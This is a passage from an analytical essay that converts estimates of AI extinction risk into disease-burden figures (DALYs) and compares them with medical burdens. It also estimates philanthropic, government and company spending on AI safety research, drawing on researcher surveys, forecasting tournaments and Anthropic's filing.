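| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the last column, the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, most of the planner's tolerance for risk comes from the longer lives. Jones's model weights future years by a discount rate of 1% plus the death rate, so a life is worth:

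Without AI: 1 ÷ (1% + 1%) = 50 years  
With AI: 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%) = 67 years  
1 − 50 ÷ 67 = 25%

The planner would accept a 25% risk for the longer lives alone. More consumption adds little because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer. Jones argues in slides from October 2025, *A.I. & Economic Growth*, that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

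These figures assume a choice between AI now and no AI at all, but people who want to slow AI down usually propose a delay. In Jones's example, each year of delay leads to the deaths of 0.5% of the population. Ignoring lost consumption, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. It would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 5% to 4%, but not if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%.

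Jones notes that his model leaves out investment in safety, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* allows for a pause, and pausing is best in some cases according to his corrected code, released in August 2025. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Lashkari cites, show that slower adoption can be best when a technology may do irreversible damage and people are still learning how dangerous it is.

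The prospect of medical gains is therefore a real argument against some safety measures, especially long pauses that would reduce the risk only slightly, but it is a poor argument against research grants. A university team can study how models work without delaying any cures, and in Gan's model a company can expand its safety research at its customers' expense without changing when new capabilities arrive. If AI would let people live to 200, they would have more to lose from extinction, so research that made extinction less likely without slowing AI would be worth more.

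## Measuring the burden of a catastrophe that has not happened

Anyone who wants to set AI beside asthma or heart disease has to turn a probability into DALYs. Suppose there is a 1% chance, as in Jones's baseline, that AI kills everyone within ten years, and count only the 335 million people in the United States:

1% ÷ 10 years = 0.1% a year  
0.1% × 335 million people = 335,000 expected deaths a year  
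335,000 × 40 remaining years each = 13.4 million DALYs a year

The 40 years are roughly the remaining life expectancy of the average American, who is about 40. There is no term for disability because the catastrophe kills everyone. Dividing by ten slightly understates the annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, a 1% chance over a decade works out to 0.1005% a year rather than 0.1%, and a 10% chance works out to 1.05% rather than 1%.

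The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher probability. The comparisons come from the 2019 data that Ballreich and colleagues used.

| Chance within ten years | Expected US deaths a year | DALYs a year | A similar burden in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33,500 | 1.34 million | Asthma (1.4 million) |
| 1% | 335,000 | 13.4 million | Heart disease and high blood pressure (12.3 million) |
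| 10% | 3.35 million | 134 million | More than all diseases and injuries together (111 million) |

About 3 million Americans die each year, most of them old. A 10% risk over a decade adds more expected deaths a year than that, and the victims would be of every age, so the figure in the last row is possible.

The 111 million DALYs were also actually lost, whereas the 13.4 million will never appear in any data set. If the risk of extinction over the decade is 1%, there is a 99% chance that extinction causes no DALYs in that time and a 1% chance that it causes 13.4 billion.

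### Life tables, discounting and the horizon

The 40 remaining years are based on Americans' life expectancy, but burden studies use a longer one. The Global Burden of Disease study counts the years lost to each death using a life table built from the lowest death rates recorded at each age. In recent versions, a newborn is expected to live almost 90 years and a 40-year-old about 50 more. At 50 years per death, the 1% risk amounts to 16.8 million DALYs a year. This figure is fairer to compare with the 111 million, which the study calculated with the same kind of table.

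Jones instead follows a person who is 40 today and will have only 30 years left if the danger arrives in a decade, which would lower the figure to about 10 million. A burden study would not make this adjustment, because it counts whoever is alive when the deaths occur, and births keep the average age of the population from rising by ten years each decade.

The Global Burden of Disease study also discounted future years of life at 3% a year until its 2010 round. At that rate, 40 lost years count as about 23, and the 13.4 million DALYs become 7.8 million. Discounting reduces the burden of most diseases by a smaller proportion, because their victims tend to be older and so lose fewer years. Ten lost years, for example, count as 8.6.

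Whether to discount later deaths is a separate choice. Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year, so a death ten years from now counts for roughly 10% less than one today. If a researcher applies the same discount rate to the burden of heart disease over the same ten years, the totals for heart disease and the catastrophe fall by about the same proportion, and the comparison hardly changes.

The horizon matters much more. If the same 1% is spread over a longer period, the annual burden falls in proportion.

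| How the 1% risk is measured | DALYs a year |
|---|---|
| Ten years, 40 years lost per death | 13.4 million |
| Ten years, standard life table | 16.8 million |
| Ten years, lost years discounted at 3% | 7.8 million |
| Twenty years, 40 years lost per death | 6.7 million |
| A hundred years, 40 years lost per death | 1.3 million |

The life table and the discount rate together can change the result by a factor of about two. The horizon changes it by a factor of ten, and the probabilities in the first table change it by a factor of a hundred. Disputes about the burden of AI are therefore mostly about the probability and the period it covers.

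People often misstate the period that a risk estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the estimate correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Spreading a 10% risk over about four years instead of ten raises the annual burden from 134 million DALYs to 335 million. Shendruk's main complaint is that no data support such estimates, which is largely true of other people's estimates too.

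### What AI researchers told a survey

The largest set of estimates comes from the survey that Jones cites, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues took the survey. Each received at most one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

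| What AI would cause this outcome through | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Only the last version can be converted into an annual burden, because the other two have no end date. Treating all of the 5% as extinction gives:

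5% ÷ 100 years = 0.05% a year  
0.05% × 335 million people × 40 years = 6.7 million DALYs a year

Using the mean of 14.4% instead of the median would nearly triple the burden, to 19.3 million. The median reflects a typical researcher's estimate, while a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean upwards. The mean is the better choice if each respondent is equally likely to be right, because expected harm is an average over possibilities, but the median is better if many of the extreme answers are careless. The survey data are not enough to determine which assumption is correct.

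The survey also does not show how the risk is distributed over the century. If all of the 5% falls in the next ten years, the burden is 67 million DALYs a year for that decade and zero afterwards. The total over the century is the same as if the risk were spread evenly, but the two patterns would call for very different research budgets today.

The median for the second probability in the table was twice the median for the first. It should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific way for things to go wrong seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. Adding a 100-year limit barely changed the answers. Respondents may have expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may not have thought much about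 the date.

Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the corresponding date for every occupation was 2116. If machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

Ezra Karger and colleagues found an even larger effect in a study that Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Dividing the 13.4 million DALYs by a million leaves about 13, roughly a third of the DALYs from one average death.

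Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are less suggestible, because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who already fear a danger are also likely to spend more time thinking about it.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took existential risk for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate the field's concern.

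How much they overstate it depends on how lopsided the responses were. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. About 40% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. With a threefold bias, the share among all researchers would be about 18%:

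(18% × 3) ÷ (18% × 3 + 82%) = 40%

Even if the bias were strong, nearly one researcher in five would still have an estimate that implies an enormous burden. Another commenter suggested testing for this bias by inviting a smaller random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each around $100 to take part.

Other survey results show what researchers want, but these preferences can't be converted into DALYs because they don't include a probability of harm. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. About 35% thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests opinion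 has shifted, although the two surveys asked different questions.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts, who know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting, and superforecasters, who forecast well but don't specialize in AI. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least one person in ten by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Lee's letter compared these estimates, among others, with the military budget.

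"At least one in ten" leaves a wide range of possible tolls. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest, gathers forecasts from the website Metaculus that help to narrow it. Forecasters there gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe did occur. Multiplied together, these make 17%. They also gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more. The average share of people killed is then:

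68% × 95% + 32% × 10% = 68%

This is a minimum, since each category could include worse outcomes. The table spreads the expected American deaths over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 and counts 40 years of life lost per death.

| Forecast | Chance by 2100 | DALYs a year if 10% die | DALYs a year if 68% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.4 million | 2.5 million |
| AI experts | 12% | 2.1 million | 14 million |
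| Metaculus | 17% | 3.0 million | 20 million |

The assumption about severity matters as much as the choice between superforecasters and experts. The contest entry estimates that, if AI as capable as people arrives by 2070, humanity has a 14.3% chance of suffering an AI catastrophe from which it could recover. Such an event would not be an existential catastrophe, but it might kill 800 million people or more, so a DALY count that covers only extinction leaves out deaths it should include.

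Breaking the problem into steps has not led experts to agree. In 2022, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a framework that divides the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities. According to the contest entry, reviewers who used the framework reached estimates that differed by about six orders of magnitude.

### Whose forecasts deserve weight

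One way to choose between forecasters is to look at their records. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd, who took part and expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters thought AI would need until the end of 2026 to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined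 annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

AI researchers' forecasts have also been far off. Katja Grace has led the survey of these researchers four times, most recently in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd reports that the median respondent in the 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

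It's tempting to conclude that superforecasters are also too relaxed about extinction. Whether they are depends on why their estimates were low. Consider two forecasters who both put the risk at 2%:

First forecaster: 20% chance of very powerful AI × 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe = 2%  
Second forecaster: 80% chance of very powerful AI × 2.5% chance that it causes a catastrophe = 2%

If recent progress persuades the first forecaster to raise the 20% to 80%, the estimate rises to 8%. The second forecaster already expected fast progress, so it gives them no reason to change their estimate. Todd's results are a good reason to ask superforecasters how they reached 2%, and to discount that figure if it relied on expecting slow progress.

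Researchers seem to treat as separate questions when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause extinction. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The missed predictions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Todd says a big reason for his own early errors was that he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. One wrong guess about that trend could spoil forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue at once. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and those forecasts, like forecasts of extinction, concern effects outside the laboratory.

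Small probabilities are hard to score in any case. Imagine that one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. Even if the second forecaster was right, there was about a 5% chance of that:

0.99^300 = 0.05

It takes around 300 such cases without the event occurring to provide strong evidence against the higher figure, and there won't be 300 chances to observe whether AI causes extinction.

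AI may soon provide more forecasts, but it doesn't remove this obstacle. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. His first example is the conditional forecast, which asks how one event would change the chance of another. A funder of safety research needs this kind of forecast because the value of a grant depends on the risk with and without it.

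Present evidence does not justify treating any one group's probability as the standard. Hubinger's knowledge of Anthropic's models and the superforecasters' skill on resolved questions are both relevant, but neither is a record of predicting extinction. A researcher who reports a single DALY figure for AI hides the most important choice, which is the probability used. It would be more honest to give the burden at several probabilities and say which forecasters support each one.

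### Harm that AI has already done

Some harm from AI can already be observed, and incident databases are meant to record it. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports, many from the press, of events where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

Both can show what kinds of things go wrong, but counting incidents doesn't measure their burden. In a database that gives every event one entry, a fatal crash involving a self-driving car counts as much as a chatbot that insults a customer. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents one year, including the death of a 30-year-old who loses 50 years of life, and 100 the next, all embarrassing chatbot answers. The count has doubled, but the burden has fallen from at least 50 DALYs to almost none.

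A count also leaves out exposure. One entry may concern a single person or a product that millions use. If incidents double while use of AI triples, there are fewer incidents per use even though the total has grown. Attention from journalists can also raise the count without any change in how often things go wrong.

Measuring the burden is harder still, because the deaths already appear elsewhere in the statistics. If someone kills themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, a burden study records the death under self-harm. As Wang complained about smoking, the list of causes has no place for what lies behind the immediate one. Epidemiologists estimate the effect of smoking separately, by comparing death rates in people who smoke and people who don't, and they could do the same for AI. The share of a disease that a risk factor causes is:

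P × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + P × (RR − 1)]

P is the proportion of people exposed, and RR is their risk relative to everyone else's. Take invented numbers, in which 10% of Americans confide in chatbots and this raises their risk of self-harm by 5%:

0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.5%

Ballreich and colleagues' data include 1.9 million DALYs from self-harm in 2019. If chatbots caused 0.5% of that burden, they would account for about 9,500 DALYs. The figure would be negative if chatbots prevented more self-harm than they caused, but an incident database could not show this because it does not record the people chatbots helped.

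By the same method, 9,500 DALYs a year corresponds to a 0.0007% chance of extinction within ten years. For anyone who puts the risk much higher, its estimated burden is far more than 9,500 DALYs a year.

### How disease studies handle pandemics

Disease researchers have faced a similar problem with pandemics, which are rare and can kill millions. The Global Burden of Disease study counts deaths in the year they occur, and adds sudden surges, such as those from wars and natural disasters, separately from the usual trend. It does not include an expected toll from possible future pandemics. Its figures for 2019 therefore include no burden from COVID-19, but by 2021 the share of the world's DALYs from the category that includes the disease had doubled. A funder who followed the 2019 figures would have had no reason to prepare for the pandemic.

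Averaging over a long period avoids this problem. Jones gives a toll of 1.3 million American deaths from COVID-19. If a pandemic of that size comes once a century and each victim loses about 15 years of life, both of which are rough assumptions, the burden is:

1.3 million deaths ÷ 100 years × 15 years = 195,000 DALYs a year

That annual figure is nearly half the 2019 burden of HIV/AIDS, and it applies even in years without a pandemic. The frequency is uncertain, but the historical record narrows the plausible range. The influenza of 1918 was deadlier than COVID-19, so a rate of once in ten thousand years would be hard to defend.

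AI has no such history. The most that anyone can calculate from the record is an upper limit on the annual risk, by finding the risk at which there would be only a 5% chance of having seen no catastrophe so far. For the four years since the release of ChatGPT:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53% a year

Counting from the 1950s, when AI research began, lowers the limit to about 4% a year. Hubinger's estimate is only about 1% a year, so even seventy years without a catastrophe could not rule it out, and the systems of the 1950s are a poor guide to today's. The risk of extinction is even harder to judge from the record, because people can only ever look back on a record without one.

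Epidemiologists can also learn from outbreaks that never became pandemics. Large outbreaks are rarer than small ones, and researchers can use how quickly the numbers fall with size to estimate the chance of an outbreak larger than any on record. Incident databases might one day support similar estimates for AI, if they recorded how many people each incident hurt and how badly. Those estimates would assume that the largest disasters are bigger versions of ordinary ones. This assumption is reasonable for influenza, which spreads the same way whether it infects a thousand people or a billion. It is much less certain for AI, because a system that escapes human control may be a different kind of failure from a chatbot that gives bad advice.

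## Counting what is spent on AI safety research

Past spending should be easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, because it has already happened. The hard part is attribution, or deciding which spending counts toward which disease or risk. Health researchers do this in several ways, and the problems they run into also arise for AI.

### How disease researchers assign money

The NIH funds individual projects and works out its spending on each disease afterwards. Software compares each project's description with lists of terms for the NIH's categories. A project can match several categories, and its full cost then counts in each. Suppose a $1 million project studies why people with HIV so often develop tuberculosis. It adds $1 million each to the totals for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and infectious diseases, so the sum of those three totals counts the project as $3 million.

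Counting a project's full cost under every disease it addresses suits a patient group that wants to know how much research bears on tuberculosis, but it is less suitable for comparing shares of a budget. The $23.7 billion that Ballreich and colleagues matched to 46 diseases may include some projects more than once, in which case those diseases received less than 60% of the NIH's money. Splitting each project's cost between its diseases would avoid double counting, but someone would have to decide how much to assign to each disease.

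Many rare diseases have no NIH category, so the economists Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat searched grant records for disease names when they studied lobbying over such diseases. They checked this keyword method against the NIH's categories in an appendix. A keyword search can miss a useful project that never names the disease, and it can include a grant application in which a yeast biologist mentions cancer once to make the work look relevant.

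The language model that Schmallenbach and colleagues used also allowed multiple matches, and linked each paper to about 1.3 diseases on average.

None of these methods accounts well for basic research that serves no single disease. The NIH's system may list a project on how cells copy their DNA under genetics but under no disease. A keyword search finds the project only if the applicant named a disease, and its papers can't be linked to a disease if their headings point to none. This matters little when researchers compare diseases, as long as basic research helps all of them about equally. It matters more for AI safety, where the dispute is usually about total spending.

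A study of how language models store facts resembles the DNA project. It might help someone detect a deceptive model or build a better one, and the researchers doing the study may not know which. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like the project on HIV and tuberculosis because it clearly serves two purposes. A researcher can count all, half or none of its cost as safety spending.

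In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability research, much as Dean and Larsen would. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but a count of safety research on the same terms would leave out much of the field, since a good deal of safety work needs only a few clever people and little computing power.

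### What philanthropists give

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated total AI safety spending at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Ord estimated $10–50 million for 2020. Some papers from 2025 still compare the risk with 2020 spending. By 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was directing more than $60 million a year to AI risk on its own.

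Adding up funders' grants is a simple way to update these figures, but it can count the same dollar twice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $46 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave about $4 million. But Open Philanthropy had given that last fund $3.1 million, and about two thirds of the fund's grants went to AI safety:

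$46 million + $30 million + $4 million = $80 million  
$80 million − (2/3 × $3.1 million) = $78 million

Grant records also don't show when the money is spent, or whether it is spent at all. An $11 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, was meant to last five years. The FTX Future Fund awarded roughly $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and some of the money may never have arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, and counting that as a year's spending would greatly overstate what the field spent that year.

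Giving has grown quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its AI safety grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is more than tripling its giving, and Longview moved about three times as much money in the first half of the year as in the whole of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

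The overlaps between funders have also grown. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, is distributing about $20 million in its first round, but the money comes partly from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving also supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The safest rule is to count each dollar when the original donor gives it, which removes Lightcone Commons from the list.

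The next table does this for 2026. Only some of its figures come directly from the funders.

| Funder | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 240 | 400 | Twice 12% or 20% of its giving in 2025 |
| Longview | 177 | 354 | First half of 2026, and twice that |
| OpenAI Foundation | 60 | 250 | Part of a planned $1 billion |
| Macroscopic | 50 | 100 | Half or all of its planned giving |
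| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 40 | Its own plan |
| Smaller funds | 20 | 30 | Rough estimate without overlaps |
| Total | 567 | 1,174 | |

Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant, so its AI safety spending here is an estimate. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and about 12% of its money had historically gone to AI safety. The higher figure is what it would have spent on AI safety if that share had risen to 20%.

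The figure for the OpenAI Foundation depends on what counts as AI safety. The foundation has four causes, and one of them, "AI resilience", covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. If the foundation splits its money evenly between the four causes, AI resilience gets $250 million. If it then splits that $250 million evenly between the four areas within AI resilience, model safety gets about $60 million.

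Longview's figure may be too high because it includes money Longview moved for clients, some of whom may appear elsewhere in the table. Even so, philanthropists are probably giving at least seven times as much as in 2023. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the largest donors have supported the field for years, so AI's new prominence has not yet brought in many large new ones.

These grants also pay for many things besides research. Coefficient Giving funds courses, events, offices and career advice, which may produce future researchers but no findings this year.

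### Governments and universities

Government figures are older and harder to combine. In April 2023 the United Kingdom announced £100 million, about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its job included international coordination and regulation, so not all of the money was for research. The US institute had a budget of $10 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, announced $20 million of safety grants for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy and belongs in the philanthropic total.

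If the British money lasted two to three years, these programmes together cost governments about $60–80 million a year. Other countries have programmes too, and some budgets will have changed since. A range of $50–200 million for 2026 allows for both, though the upper end is a guess.

The estimate for universities has the widest range relative to its size. In 2023, academic funding for AI safety that came from neither philanthropists nor the NSF's special programme was probably about $1 million, with a plausible range from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure counts only funding for academics who are explicitly concerned with catastrophic risks. The high figure includes research on topics such as making models more reliable or easier to understand, which safety researchers would find useful even if it was not done with extinction in mind. This is the basic-research problem again, and it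 makes the top of the range almost 300 times the bottom.

The same student's salary can be counted in several of these totals. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning very capable AI. If one of those grants paid a doctoral student, the salary could be counted as company, university or philanthropic spending, depending on who does the counting.

### Why company spending is hardest to count

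Companies hold most of the money, and they do not arrange their accounts by purpose. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run a safety experiment in the afternoon. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed view of a leading AI lab's finances. Gan reports that the filing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that Anthropic plans and assesses in total, not by individual workload. Gan therefore had to take the safety share from a separate document.

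Other listing documents give more detail on research in general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divided spending at three companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9,700 million | $4,100 million | 42% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | 45% |
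| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | 59% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, and their figures come from the documents they published for their share sales. Anthropic's figures come from press reports. None of the three breakdowns lists safety spending separately. Z.ai's, for example, includes the amount it spent on training models but doesn't show whether it spent anything on making them safe.

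Some of what a company does for safety doesn't appear as an expense in its accounts. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. These decisions cost revenue, possibly a lot, but they aren't research, so a count of research spending should leave out the lost revenue.

Companies also describe themselves differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic plays down the danger from AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing, because it wants investors to see a normal company. A company addressing regulators or worried voters has the opposite incentive. Neither incentive is a reason to dismiss a company's figures, but an outside audit would make them easier to trust.

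### Headcount

One way to estimate spending without using financial accounts is to multiply the number of safety researchers by the cost of employing each one, which is roughly twice their salary once taxes, offices and equipment are included. Around 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, probably had between 25 and 95 safety researchers altogether. At $300,000 to $600,000 a year each, their estimated combined cost is about $32 million a year.

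Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March 2026 that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats around 300, so at $600,000 each:

300 × $600,000 = $180 million

The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control is three times as large, probably because it includes people outside companies. Job titles may also explain some of the gap. An engineer who spends half the week testing a model for dangerous abilities may belong to a product team, and a "safety" team may spend its time blocking spam.

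Headcount is also becoming a worse measure because AI systems now do much of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, says that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An AI agent running safety experiments adds to compute spending but not to headcount.

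### Publications

Outsiders can also count what companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each as safety research or not from its title. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

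A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke agreed to add it. The sources also differ, since a company lists far fewer items on its front page than in an index of papers. A title also doesn't show how much work went into a piece.

The more serious objection is that leading labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, because rivals would use it. If a lab with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects published eight of each, half its publications would be about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are. By contrast, DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models, which lowers safety's share. Finke replied that successful capability research ought to appear eventually, perhaps after six months. If much of it never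 does, we can't infer the share of effort from the share of publications, and comparisons between companies mostly reflect their publishing habits.

The trend within one company is a little more informative, but only if the company's publishing habits stay the same. Finke concedes that Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams are now more willing to write about their work. The 1–3% of all AI publications that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues attributed to safety has the opposite bias from a count of lab websites, because it includes thousands of university papers on capabilities. Like that count, it leaves out unpublished work at labs.

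### Compute

Anthropic measured its compute directly for one week in July 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家. The share was about 12% for the research that AI systems carried out.

Anthropic calls the 6% conservative. It leaves out mixed-purpose research, and it leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask for and what the model produces. The company also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the share of effort. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a lab has 20 safety researchers and 80 capability researchers, and that each capability researcher uses four times as much compute:

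Safety: 20 × 1 = 20 units  
Capability: 80 × 4 = 320 units  
20 ÷ 340 = 5.9%

A lab could therefore report the same 6% as Anthropic with a fifth of its researchers working on safety, or with only 6% of them if everyone used the same amount.

The measurement is also uncertain because it covers only eight days and, as Gan notes, relied on best-effort labels. The usual share may be higher if the company was training a large model during that period, or lower if it was running a big safety experiment.

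Compute has an advantage over the other measures because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Auditors could confirm that a job ran on 10,000 chips for a week, but they would still need a rule for classifying mixed-purpose research.

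Dean and Larsen's proposal includes an invented example of such a report, in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers. Counting the other research as safety again gives 5.9% of research compute (4 of 68), very close to Anthropic's share. Adding the classifiers would double the amount that counts as safety.

### From shares to dollars

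A share becomes a sum of money only when someone knows the size of the whole. Gan took two useful figures from Anthropic's filing. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year, which leaves at least 73% for research, developing models, internal use and people who use Claude without paying. If all of that 73% was research:

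$5.56 billion × 4 quarters = $22.2 billion a year  
73% × $22.2 billion = $16.2 billion  
6% × $16.2 billion = $970 million

If free users and internal work took a third of the 73%, the result would be $650 million. By either figure, one company's compute for safety research, at the mid-2026 rate, costs at least 20 times what headcount suggests four companies spent in 2023, and several times the cost of all Olson's passengers. Counting salaries made sense when safety researchers mostly needed laptops, but it now leaves out most of the spending.

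The same method puts Anthropic's 2025 total at about $250 million, which is 6% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI attributes to research compute. This assumes the safety share was still 6%, since nobody has published the share for 2025. The 2025 spending figures seem fairly solid. Epoch AI's figures from press reports imply that research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, and the filing later showed that at least 62% went on something other than serving paying customers.

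This growth complicates the complaint that safety is falling behind. If a company keeps safety at 6% of its compute budget and that budget quadruples, its safety budget quadruples too. The ratio of safety to capability research doesn't improve, but anyone asking whether another dollar of safety research is worth its cost has to consider a safety budget four times as large.

Dollar figures may still understate what the company gives up. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it can afford researchers, but it is short of chips. According to the filing, demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that Anthropic sells customers less compute than they would buy to keep chips for research. If that is right, the company gives up more than the machine's rent for each hour of computing it uses on a safety experiment.

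There is no equivalent figure for OpenAI or Google. Applying Anthropic's 6% to them would be a guess, because whether a company publishes its share may depend on how large the share is. For compute, the low estimate in the next table therefore counts only Anthropic's safety spending. The high estimate adds twice that amount as an assumed total for all other companies. Both estimates include $180 million for staff.

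| Source of money | Date | Range ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
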